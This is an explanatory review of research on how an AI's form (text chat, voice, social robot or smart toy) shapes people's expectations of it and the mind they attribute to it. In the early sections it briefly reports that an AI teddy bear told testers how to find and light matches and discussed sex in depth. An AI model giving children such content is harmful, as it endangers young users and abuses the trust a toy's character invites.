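# How the Form of an AI Changes What People Expect and Believe About It: Text Chat, Voice Assistants, Social Robots and Smart Toys

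## The four forms and the cues they carry

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that composes replies to what people write or say to it. People meet these models as text in a chat window, as a voice from a speaker or phone, through a robot that moves and seems to look at them, or inside a stuffed animal or doll. Each of these is a form factor, or form for short. For about thirty years, researchers have studied how a machine's form changes what people think of it, and much of that work predates machines that could hold a conversation.

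One model can power all four forms, even though their casings and users differ. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, has done so. Most of its users typed to it in ChatGPT or talked to it through ChatGPT's voice mode. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) connected it to a small 3D-printed robot with seven motors, which made one of five gestures to suit each reply. The Singapore toymaker FoloToy used it in a $99 teddy bear called Kumma, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported that OpenAI later suspended FoloToy, after the consumer group PIRG found that the bear explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, talked in depth about sex.

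### Form, modality, embodiment, presence and cue

A modality is a channel of communication, such as text or speech. It is only one part of a form, and one form can use several modalities. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026), a survey of research on robots that run on language models, lists 71 papers that used voice and 53 that used text, and many papers appear in both lists.

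Embodiment means having a body, physical or on a screen, through which the AI acts or expresses itself. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviews six notions of the term. The most general requires only that a system and its environment can each affect the other's state. For social robots, the paper combines this two-way coupling with the idea that postures, arm movements and facial expressions carry social information.

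Physical presence is a narrower cue, meaning that the body is in the same room as the user rather than on a screen. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) separated the effect of presence from that of having a body. People moved books with the same humanoid robot, which either stood in front of them or appeared on live video. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it either way, but were more willing to carry out an unusual request when it was in the room.

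Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments of this kind and concluded that a robot's physical presence matters more than its having a physical body. Robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in the room than on a screen, while a robot on a screen and an animated character on a screen drew much the same responses. Li tallied the direction of the effects rather than their size, so the survey doesn't show how much difference presence makes. The issue remains unsettled. Hindi (2026), in *Do robots need bodies?*, reports on a *Science Robotics* paper from the University of Michigan that finds the evidence mixed and suggests it is more useful to ask when, where and for whom a physical robot makes a difference. Handing over objects probably requires a physical robot, for example, but a test of persuasive speech may not.

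A cue is a feature that people read as a sign of a person or a mind, such as intonation, a name, a gaze or a touch. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, distinguish a cue from a signal, which is what the observer takes the cue to mean. A smile is a cue, and the happiness that someone reads into it is a signal. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, draw a related distinction between humanlikeness, which designers build in, and anthropomorphism, which is the act of attributing human qualities to something that is not human. In their example, a robot with humanlike eyes backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. The designer chose the eyes and the movement but had much less control over how onlookers interpreted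 them.

### What each form adds and takes away

| Form | What it typically adds | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | A written record; room for labels, links and sources; time to think before replying | Voice, face, body |
| Voice assistant | Intonation, accent, emotional tone, timing; use with busy hands | A screen, and so a place for labels, sources and a record |
| Social robot | Face, gaze, gesture, a shared space, sometimes touch | A written record; the feeling that nobody is watching |
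| Smart toy | A soft body to hold, a character, a microphone that may stay on | A screen; an adult as the intended user |

These are general tendencies, since some speakers have displays and some robots carry a tablet on the chest. A plain chat window also carries cues, because fluent language and back-and-forth conversation resemble dealing with a person. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when the number came with an explanation in words, or when they could ask for one.

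Speech carries cues that text lacks. In *Disclosure by Design*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out that listeners automatically process intonation, accent and emotional inflection as signs of who is speaking and with what intent. But a telephone caller has only the voice to go on, with no equivalent of the "AI assistant" label that a chat service can print at the top of the window.

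*Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) shows most clearly what a robot's body contributes. In the study, 32 people used the same model, an early GPT-3.5 that is now long out of date, as text chat, as a voice and as the humanoid robot Pepper. For the voice version, the researchers hid Pepper behind a black screen. Each person did one kind of task with all three versions: learning to make a café drink, haggling over a second-hand item, packing for a trip or making up a story.

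Pepper lowered its arms and tilted its head when it had finished speaking, so people knew when to answer. When the robot was hidden, they could not tell and either talked over it or waited too long. People learning to make a drink liked the robot's eye contact and felt supported by it, but those inventing a story felt hurried. One admitted to saying "more random stuff" when the robot was looking at them than in the text chat. The same cue can help in one task and get in the way in another, which is a reason to distrust any general claim about whether faces are good for an AI.

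A toy's character and intended customer matter at least as much as its body. Companies market AI toys to young children (CBS News, *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*, 2026), but PIRG found that the model inside may be one its developer intended only for adults (Landymore, *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*). New York law defines AI toys as toys with built-in AI chatbots, such as stuffed animals, dolls and robots that converse with children over the internet (TechSpot, *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots*, 2026). The state forbids their manufacture and sale for five years from the end of February 2027 (Cluley, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026).

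Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* reports that, of four AI toys PIRG tested, one recorded all the time and another kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking. A microphone is not a cue in the sense above. People have learned to expect one in a phone, but very little about a teddy bear suggests it, so a child may not know it is there.

### Two meanings of "disclosure"

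The literature uses "disclosure" in two senses. Self-disclosure means that a user tells the AI something personal, such as a worry, a diagnosis or a secret. Identity disclosure means that the user is told they are dealing with an AI, for example through a label at the top of a chat window, a recorded announcement at the start of a call, or the AI's truthful answer to "Am I talking to a human?"

Gausen and colleagues warn that people who do not realise they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information they would otherwise have kept back. A form with no good place for identity disclosure may therefore change how much people disclose about themselves. They need not always disclose more, since some people might say more to a machine because no human is listening.

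### Why cues matter: two theories

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass ran a long series of experiments to test whether findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer or a television replaced one of the people. Most did. In *The Media Equation*, they report that people are polite to computers, treat a machine with a female voice differently from one with a male voice, and react to a large face on a screen as though it had come too close. The idea that people respond to machines as they do to other people is called Computers Are Social Actors.

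In the politeness experiment of 1994, a computer taught participants twenty facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance on either the same computer or an identical one in the next room. People tend to judge someone more kindly to their face, and these participants did the same with the computer. Their average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. They used computers daily and knew that the machine had no feelings. Reeves and Nass attributed the politeness to evolution. They argued that only living things behaved socially for almost all of human history, so the brain responds to social behaviour automatically, whatever its source. Nass and Moon later argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results, because people could respond this way without believing that the computer was like a person.

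Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated that experiment with 132 participants, up from about twenty in the original comparison. The two groups gave the same score, 5.7. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it is ordinary. Alternatively, people today may assume that all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines. The original study also had only ten people to a group, so the effect may have been much smaller than it looked, in which case it has declined little.

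Whichever is right, the failed replication bears on the four forms less than its title suggests. Both experiments deliberately stripped the computer of social cues. It had no voice or picture, and it called itself "this computer", never "I". The replication therefore undermines the claim that people need hardly any cues to respond socially, but it doesn't test how they respond to something with many cues, such as a talking bear. Even so, the claim that people treat machines just as they treat people looks too strong for robots as well. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a test of everyday considerateness to robots and found that participants did not show them the consideration they show humans. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* assumes, rather than shows, that the theory will hold for chatbots, on the grounds that they are still new and give off richer social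 cues than a desktop computer.

Lombard and Xu try to repair the theory by ranking the cues. Face, gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape are primary, meaning any one of them is enough to set off a social response. Size, motion, wording and a machine-sounding voice are secondary and work less reliably. A robot or a plush toy therefore ranks well above a chat window. But the ranking dates from 2021, before chatbots wrote as fluently as they do now, and may well underrate language. Lombard and Xu do allow that responsiveness alone can be enough to set off a social response, and modern chatbots are very responsive.

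The other theory starts from the person. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three things decide how readily someone anthropomorphizes:

- **Knowledge of humans.** People know what it is like to be a person and have a lifetime's experience of others, and *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review about children and voice assistants, describes how they reason from that knowledge to the hidden workings of a machine. Features such as eyes or a voice bring it to mind, as Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* explains.
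- **The wish to predict.** People want to understand and control what is around them, and treating a puzzling object as though it had intentions offers a way to do so. Waytz, in *Making meaning by seeing human*, calls this effectance motivation, a term from the psychologist Robert White.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack connection to other people are more likely to find a companion in a thing.

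Form acts most directly on the first of these, since a face or voice brings knowledge about humans to mind. The other two depend heavily on the user and the situation, so the theory predicts that the same smart speaker will seem to have more of a mind to a lonely owner than to a sociable one. Reeves and Nass, by contrast, held that their effects applied to everybody. The theory also allows for a child giving a silent toy bear a personality. If the bear can talk back, the child still imagines a personality for it, and its replies add strong cues.

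### Why comparisons between products mislead

If a survey found that owners of AI toys were more attached to their devices than ChatGPT users were to ChatGPT, the toy's plush body would be only one of several possible explanations. The toy also differs from the chat window in voice, touch, name and character. Its users are children, while ChatGPT's are mostly adults, and they play with it instead of asking it practical questions. The toy may also use a different model, and the toymaker has written its own instructions for it.

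Using the same model in two forms does not by itself isolate the effect of a body. Abu-raddaha and colleagues had six people solve a small crossword with help from a little robot running GPT-4o and from the voice-only version of ChatGPT, which ran on the same model. The participants rated ChatGPT's helpfulness at 4.33 out of 5 and the robot's at 2.83. But the robot also spoke in a deliberately robotic voice, kept its replies to about thirty words and needed a button press to begin, while ChatGPT sounded natural and participants could simply talk to it. Participants themselves mentioned the voice and the button. On average, they were exactly neutral about which of the two they trusted more for correct answers. Six people are too few for any of these numbers to be strong evidence, and a larger sample would still not have separated the effect of the body from that of the voice.

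Kim and colleagues came closer, because their hidden voice and their visible robot were the same machine. Differences crept in all the same. Speech recognition made mistakes that typing does not, so failures were most common with the voice, less so with the robot and rarest in text, and the researchers attribute the differences in satisfaction to those failures. People also wrote longer messages than they spoke, which means that the model was answering different questions in each form. Ratings of how humanlike, likeable or intelligent the AI seemed did not differ significantly between the three versions, though with 32 people and widely scattered answers a real difference could easily have gone unseen. (How researchers measure the mind that people attribute to an AI is a subject of its own.)

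Comparisons within a single form have the same problem. Phillips and de Visser show that researchers have used "humanlike" for robots that have little in common, including some with a detailed face and no body, so two studies of "humanlike robots" may cover very different robots.

Researchers can separate the effects of different cues. In a 1993 experiment that Lombard and Xu describe, Nass and Jonathan Steuer varied the voice people heard independently of the computer box it came from, and the voice had more influence on how accurate and fair an evaluation seemed. To isolate the effect of a whole form in this way, a study has to keep the model and its words the same while the form changes. It then measures only how the form affects people's response to those words. But a form also changes the conversation itself, by making people speak in shorter sentences or blurt things out under a robot's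 gaze, and a fixed script removes these changes along with unrelated variation. A study with free conversation captures them, together with any errors the form causes.

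## What people expect each form to be able to do

An expectation is a prediction about ability, for example that a smart speaker will understand a Glasgow accent or that a robot will remember a name. A belief about mind concerns whether the machine thinks or feels, and it doesn't always match what people expect the machine to do. Someone may expect a smart speaker to understand everything while being sure that it feels nothing, and a child may think a toy bear gets lonely without expecting it to be good at sums.

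*Perceived Robot Capability* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2015) measured expectations by asking people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that a robot could do things such as the laundry, looking after a pet and following the direction of a conversation. Some people will read one of the items, "understanding my emotions", as a skill and others as a kind of feeling.

### How a gap opens

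An expectation gap is the difference between what an AI's form leads people to expect and what the AI can do. A person infers an ability from the form and acts on that inference, usually by asking for something. The next time, the person trusts the system less if it fell short and more if it did better than expected.

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana in the winter of 2014–15. All but one had started by playing with the assistant, for instance by looking for jokes its developers had written. The jokes worked, and some users then expected practical requests to go as smoothly, which they didn't. One woman whose commands kept failing said of her assistant, "she nailed the jokes though". After a task had failed a few times, usually two to six, people stopped asking for it and used the assistant only for simple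 jobs such as reminders. Phone calls were the task they most often refused to trust it with, because they feared ringing the wrong person.

Users who knew less about technology expected more at first, and when a request failed they tended to blame their own wording. Those who knew more expected little and were quite forgiving when the assistant failed. The study had only fourteen volunteers, mostly British and mostly using Siri, so it can't show how common these reactions were. The assistants they used were also far cruder than today's.

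These users at least knew when the assistant had failed. In *Warning: This Robot is Not What it Seems!*, Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020) point out that when a robot can do less than people expect, those who notice are disappointed, while those who don't keep trusting it to do something it can't.

### The adaptation gap

Komatsu and Yamada (2011), in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, put the idea as a subtraction. The adaptation gap (AG) is the function a user perceives after an interaction minus the function the user expected beforehand:

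AG = F(after) − F(before)

Researchers have predicted that most people will be disappointed and stop using a machine if it proves less capable than they expected. If it proves more capable they will carry on, and if it merely matches their expectations they will regard it as a mere instrument. A humanlike robot with halting speech would therefore do badly, while a plain-looking one that turned out to be capable would do well.

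In one experiment, 20 Japanese students played a video game in which they guessed 100 times which of three hills hid a gold coin. A robot beside them suggested a hill and was right 60% of the time. Ten students played with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which made its suggestions by barking once, twice or three times, and the other ten played with a Lego robot that beeped. The nine students who found the robot better than they had expected liked it more afterwards, by about 4.9 points on a scale that ran to 63. The ten who found it worse liked it less, by about 3.4 points. The researchers left one student out of the comparison because the robot had matched that student's expectations.

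This experiment is weaker support than it seems, because it links surprise to liking but gives no evidence that a robot's form causes the surprise. The researchers sorted students afterwards by whether the robot had exceeded or fallen short of their expectations, rather than setting those expectations themselves. The pleasantly surprised group had started with an average expectation of 43% and the disappointed group with 69%, which left the first group more room for a pleasant surprise and the second more room for disappointment. The students also expected about as much from the Lego machine as from the dog.

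Komatsu and Yamada hoped that designers could lower people's expectations and then let the machine exceed them. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in text chat in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. Each of 162 people worked with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a randomly assigned description that presented it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before the chat began, people who had read that the model was better rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, against 4.8 for those who had read that it was worse.

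After three tasks, the oversold users had lowered their ratings of the model and the undersold users had raised theirs, as the adaptation gap hypothesis predicts. The difference between the groups narrowed but did not disappear, so the oversold users still thought better of the model. Regular chatbot users were swayed as easily as the others.

The description also changed how people worked, most clearly when they were inventing humorous acronyms. People who read a description that oversold the model gave it short orders, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's own wording. Those whose description undersold it wrote longer messages and treated the job more as a collaboration. The quality of the results depended only on which model they actually had. A page of text caused these differences in behavior without any change of form, so advertising can also distort a comparison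 between products.

### What people infer from a body or a voice

Other work does find that a robot's appearance affects what people expect of it. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) describes a way to predict, from a robot's physical design, which social and physical abilities people will expect it to have before they interact with it. The paper reports that the method carries over from one social robot to another. Exposure to fictional robots also raises what people expect of real ones, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026).

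People also generalise from one skill to another. In the main experiment by Cha and colleagues, 186 people watched videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal. Depending on the video, the robot chatted about basketball, warned a man nearby that it was about to move backwards, did both, or stayed silent. Viewers rated it higher on physical chores when it talked (4.7 out of 7) than when it was silent (4.3), although talking did not change its physical abilities. In a smaller study, the researchers doubled the robot's speed, a large engineering advance, but viewers hardly raised their estimate of what it could do.

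When the robot succeeded, viewers rated the chatty version's physical ability higher than that of the version that gave warnings (5.6 against 5.2). When it dropped the meal, they rated the chatty version lower (3.9 against 4.1). Some viewers said the warnings had shown them what the robot could and couldn't do. The reversal is tentative, because the researchers found no statistically significant interaction between how the robot talked and whether it succeeded. A robot that made small talk was also a novelty in 2015, and people who talk to chatbots every day may no longer take conversation as a sign that a machine can do physical tasks such as laundry.

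A humanlike appearance can also reduce people's sense of company. Nowak and Biocca found in 2003 that people felt more presence with a less humanlike avatar than with a highly humanlike one, according to *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026). The usual explanation is that people expect realistic behaviour from a realistic figure, and the avatar doesn't deliver it. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues, in *Independent and Interactive Effects of Embodied Agent Appearance and Behavior*, found that copresence, the sense of being with someone else, was lowest when an agent's looks and behaviour were badly mismatched. Both results fit the idea of an expectation gap, though they concern felt presence rather than what people expect an agent to be able to do.

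Form also affects how quickly people expect an answer. Someone typing to a chatbot will accept a wait of a few seconds, but in spoken conversation a pause of more than about a fifth of a second can seem like hesitation. Arora and colleagues had 18 people in virtual reality talk to an avatar that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and took about two seconds to reply. Showing a loading spinner above the avatar's head during the wait made it seem less human, while having it tap its fingers or look around made it seem more lifelike.

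### Voice assistants since language models

Language models addressed some of the problems that had frustrated Luger and Sellen's users. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) studied older people using Alexa at home for a month, with a ChatGPT mode added in the third week. Exchanges failed less often in that mode than when people asked Alexa alone for information. Most of the remaining errors came from the voice equipment around the model, when the device misheard people, transcribed their words wrongly or failed to recognise that they wanted to start or stop the mode.

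People also try more things with an assistant when they think it can do more. In *Human and LLM-Based Voice Assistant Interaction* (2024), the researchers told participants at the start that the assistant ran on a language model, and they say this made participants more inquisitive and experimental.

People still have trouble being understood by voice systems. More than 80% of participants in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) expected speech recognition to understand them at least three-quarters of the time, and more than half said such technologies fail to take account of their cultural background. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how far the technology falls short of expectations. The paper suggests that people who believe the marketing about "natural" voice interaction may blame their own speech when the technology fails, much as the less technical Siri users blamed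 their wording a decade earlier.

*Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one adult with Down syndrome for nine months. Alexa helped with entertainment, information and daily routines, but it handled atypical speech poorly and needed requests to be worded in particular ways. It also lost the context from one turn to the next, which Siri's users had complained about in 2014.

Chatbots have become the standard by which people judge other products. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) examined job applicants' experiences of automated interviewers. The label "AI-powered" was enough to make some applicants expect something like ChatGPT that would build on their answers, but they got a static tool.

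### Has the gap changed direction?

In 2016, conversation was the weak point. Now a machine can often converse fluently while its memory, perception or physical skill lags well behind. Improving conversation further may not help much. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), 19 people chatted briefly with robot faces that ran on small, medium and large versions of the same model, and the larger versions did not automatically make a better impression.

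An AI's form can affect how much people expect it to remember. *Not Forgotten* (2026) argues that a humanoid robot's body leads users to expect it to remember them, and describes a memory module built to meet that expectation. In text chat, users can expect too little memory. ChatGPT can carry facts about a user from one conversation to another, but most users assume that what they reveal stays in a single session, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026). Interviewees in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) had similar assumptions, and some users opened a new chat to clear what the system knew about them. Users who expect too little memory aren't disappointed by it, but they may have told the system more than they meant it to keep.

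People are more likely to expect too much of a robot's perception. Researchers use the term "perceptual belief problem" for a mismatch between what a robot perceives and what people think it perceives. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) credits the term to Thellman and Ziemke. For example, people may assume that a robot with a narrow field of view sees everything around it, as Robinson and colleagues note in *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023).

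A robot can also misjudge how the person talking to it feels. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, gave five language models the transcripts of 25 older adults' conversations with a robot and asked the models to estimate how each person had felt. The models did fairly well on enjoyment, but when they estimated whether the person had found the conversation strange, they tended to report the most comfort for the people who had felt the least. In a live trial with a Nao robot that sent its camera images to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the four human participants rated the strangeness of the interaction at 3.5 out of 5 on average, while the model put it at 1.25. Four people is a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

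Part of the gap comes from how developers connect a model to a body. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) reviewed the standing instructions that researchers had written for language models in social robots. None described what the robot could sense, how it could move or what information it could access. A model without those facts can easily offer to do something the robot can't.

The gap between what people expect and what the machine can do has moved from an ability that users can check at once to abilities that they can't, rather than simply reversing. Users notice a misheard command within seconds and a forgotten request perhaps a day later, but they may never notice something the camera missed. If Schramm and colleagues are right about what follows when people fail to notice, users should now be less disappointed than in Siri's early days and misplace their trust more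 often. This is an inference from separate studies of different abilities. To test it, researchers would need to ask the same people what they expect of each ability and then check their answers against the machine in front of them.

### One request in four forms

Suppose a user says, "Remind me if I look unwell tomorrow," and the same model replies in every form, "Of course, I'll let you know." To do this, the system has to remember the request overnight, see the user the next day, tell illness from a bad night's sleep, and speak up unprompted.

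**Text chat.** A chat window has no eyes, so few people will think it can see them unless they send a photograph. It may well remember a request, even if the user assumes it won't, but acting on the request is harder because an ordinary chat does nothing until someone types. The form implies very little about what the chat can do, and false expectations come almost entirely from its fluent replies.

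It seems safe to assume that a voice assistant can remember a request and speak up later, since reminders are one of the things people use these assistants for most. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees told Siri who his parents were, then gave it a conditional reminder, "remind me, call mom when I get to my father's house". A phone can detect that it has arrived at an address. Asking a speaker to say something when a person looks pale sounds just as reasonable, but a speaker without a camera can't detect that, and there may be no screen to show what the assistant has stored.

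A social robot's eyes suggest that it can see, and its place in the room suggests that it will be there in the morning and could speak first. But the Nao in Lockwood and colleagues' trial took its pictures when a person started and finished speaking, so a robot set up that way would miss someone who walked past silently. It would also have to recognise the person, remember the request and judge their health from their face.

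**Smart toy.** A toy bear's eyes suggest that it can see, though there may be no camera behind them. Its character suggests a friend who will remember and want to help, but the bear may only answer when a child talks to it. A child might also take the bear's reply as a promise, when an adult might take it as part of a game. Most research on what people expect AI to be able to do has studied adults and robots, so these points about toys rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

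In every form, the most likely failure is that the AI gives no warning the next day, so the user may conclude that they look fine.

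## Attributed mind in adults, from text to voice to a robot body

Attributed mind means the capacities to think, plan and feel that a person attributes to an AI, whether or not the AI has them. Much of the research builds on a survey that Gray, Gray and Wegner published in 2007. They showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked them to compare the characters on 18 mental capacities, such as feeling afraid. The answers fell along two dimensions. Agency covers making plans and carrying them out, while experience covers having sensations and feelings. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, report that people rated the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, but about level with a dead person for experience.

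Attributing agency to a machine overlaps with expecting it to be capable, because a machine can demonstrate that it plans. Experience is harder to check, because a machine's behavior can't establish whether it feels anything. People tend to hold something morally responsible for its actions if they think it has agency, and to believe it can be wronged if they think it has experience.

Ladak and colleagues ran a similar survey with 975 people in the US and 26 entities, 14 of them AIs. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity and rated it from 0 to 100. Among the AIs, they attributed the most agency to Cicero, a program from Meta that has no body and negotiates in writing in the board game Diplomacy. They gave it about as much agency as a chicken. They attributed the most experience to a robot dog called Jennie, though far less than to an ant. This suggests that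 an AI's form can raise attributed agency or experience without raising the other, although these products differ in many other ways and participants only read about them.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure how much mind people attribute to an AI is to ask them. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten experience, such as guilt and relief.

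Researchers who study robots often use the Godspeed questionnaire of 2009, whose five short scales cover how humanlike, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. On the humanlike scale, people rate the robot between pairs of opposites. One pair, "unconscious" and "conscious", is close to attributed mind, but another is "moving rigidly" and "moving elegantly", so a robot can score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its mind.

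Researchers can check what people say about machines against how they treat them. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues paired people with bots in a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. A person who leaves money for a bot may be treating it as something that can benefit, or may just be in the habit of sharing. Other studies hide who is controlling a machine and ask people to guess. *Investigating Mind Perception in HRI through Real-Time Implicit and Explicit Measurements* (2024) had 160 people watch a human and a robot act in front of them. It asked for their opinions and also used implicit measures, which infer a judgement indirectly, for instance from reaction times.

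The methods can give different results, because people may deny that a machine has a mind and still treat it as if it had one. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) describes a systematic review that found users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. They do so most when the system uses language and responds to what they have just said.

One explanation, in the spirit of Reeves and Nass, is that people respond to social cues automatically and only work out what they believe when asked. Another is that mental words are convenient. A driver who says the satnav "thinks" the bridge is closed is describing what the device will do and probably has no theory about its inner life. People may also thank a chatbot out of habit or in the hope of a better answer, so their politeness is weak evidence that they believe it has a mind. In *It feels, therefore it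 is*, Koban and Banks (2023) also distinguish perceiving particular mental capacities in a robot from stating outright that it has a mind.

### How many people think a chatbot can feel

The estimated share of people who attribute experience to a chatbot depends heavily on the question. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents whether ChatGPT could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations, on a scale from 1 (it clearly had none) to 100 (it clearly did). According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% gave it at least some possibility of consciousness. That headline overstates the result, because the 67% includes people who only declined to rule consciousness out.

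A yes-or-no question produces a much lower figure. In a nationally representative US survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10% of people said that ChatGPT was sentient, which the survey defined as having positive and negative experiences. Twenty percent thought that at least one existing AI was sentient. In Ladak and colleagues' own study, people rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about as low as a rock's.

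These results are compatible. Someone who is almost sure that ChatGPT feels nothing can answer 5 on a 100-point scale and count towards the 67%, but would say "no" if asked plainly whether it feels anything. In Ladak and colleagues' study, participants also rated rocks, ants and people, which probably reminded them what a clear case of feeling looks like. Someone might also think ChatGPT has some kind of awareness without thinking it can feel pain or pleasure. The results suggest that most American adults weren't certain that ChatGPT lacked experience, but few believed it had any.

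More recently, in May 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether they agreed that non-human entities, such as "animals, nature, or robots", experience feelings. In total, 68% agreed and only 12% disagreed (*Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings*, 2026). Anyone who thinks dogs have feelings could agree, so the result is almost no evidence of what people believe about AI. The better surveys are older than today's models.

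Colombatto and Fleming also found that the more people used such tools, the more consciousness they attributed to ChatGPT. This seems to conflict with Heyselaar's suggestion that people stop responding socially to a technology once it becomes ordinary. The survey can't show whether use led to the attributions, since people who sense a mind in a chatbot may enjoy using it more. In an experiment that Ladak and colleagues describe, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts, which gives some support to the idea that exposure has an effect.

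What a chatbot writes also affects how conscious it seems, even in plain text. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which a language model's reflection on its own thinking and expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue made it seem more conscious to some people and less to others, perhaps because some readers are moved when a chatbot talks about its sadness and others find it fake. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such reflection and adds that references to a personal history have a similar effect.

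Haresamudram (2025), in *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens*, tested travel-planning chatbots that followed a script. People found a friendly chatbot that called itself "I" and used emoji more humanlike, lively and likeable than one with robotic wording, but not more intelligent. Typing freely instead of pressing buttons made no difference to how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

### What a voice adds

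The best-known evidence that a voice conveys a mind comes from four experiments in *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016). Participants read a script or heard someone speak it, then judged whether a human or a computer had created it. They were more likely to credit a human when they heard the script than when they read it, whether a human or a computer had actually created it.

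In the first two experiments, some participants watched a silent, subtitled video of a person performing the script. Although they could see a human face and body, they were no more likely to infer a human author than people who only read the text. The fourth experiment kept the speech but removed its natural variation in pace and intonation. The advantage of speech over text disappeared, so the effect depended on that variation and not just on hearing the words aloud.

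*The Humanizing Voice*, which Schroeder and Epley also co-wrote, studied people who disagree about politics and other polarising subjects. In three experiments, participants thought an opponent was more mentally capable when they heard that person explain a belief than when they read the same explanation. A fourth experiment again traced the impression to cues in the voice itself.

Both papers are about how people judge other people's minds, or whether they guess that a person is present. Someone who talks to a smart speaker knows that a machine composes its replies. Natural intonation might make that machine seem more thoughtful, or it might just sound like a good imitation. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities. They also predate chatbots that write fluently, so a reader in 2016 had good reason to think that any thoughtful passage came from a human.

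Later comparisons of text with voice are inconsistent. In another of Haresamudram's experiments, participants watched videos of a text chatbot, the same chatbot with a voice, or a smart speaker with that voice, all having the same conversation. They rated both chatbots as more humanlike than the speaker, and adding a voice to the chatbot made no difference to its rating. Haresamudram suspects that the videos explain the speaker's lower rating, because messages appearing on a screen are livelier to watch than a loudspeaker. A 2022 study by Ischen and colleagues, cited in the thesis, also found text assistants more humanlike than voice assistants, whereas Cohn and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot seemed more humanlike when it spoke as well as wrote.

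### What a body adds

Ladak and colleagues describe a survey from before ChatGPT in which people rated the humanlike robots Sophia and Atlas highest of eight AIs for experience and agency. This fits the expectation that a humanlike body raises attributed mind more than other forms do, but the participants were judging from photographs and had little except appearance to go on.

*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) varied an assistant's body and voice independently. Each of 800 participants watched one three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with an assistant called Otto, and 785 gave usable answers. Otto appeared as either a plain loudspeaker or the humanoid robot Epi, which has lights in its eyes and mouth. It spoke the same lines in one of four male voices: a recorded human, a modern AI-generated voice, an older text-to-speech voice from a Mac, or the human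 recording edited to sound robotic.

The edited voice was so unclear and unpleasant that 32 viewers complained, so the main results leave it out. Among the other 590 people, those who heard the human or AI-generated voice rated Otto as more humanlike than did those who heard the older voice. The difference between the human and AI-generated voices was small, and only one of the two statistical tests detected it. The body mattered much less than the voice and, unexpectedly, people rated the loudspeaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot. The published statistics imply that voice explained about 13% of the variation in these ratings and body about 1%.

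Voice also affected how lively, likeable and safe Otto seemed, but the body did not significantly affect any of these. Neither voice nor body affected how intelligent Otto seemed or how much people trusted it. The two did not interact, so a natural voice helped the loudspeaker about as much as it helped the robot.

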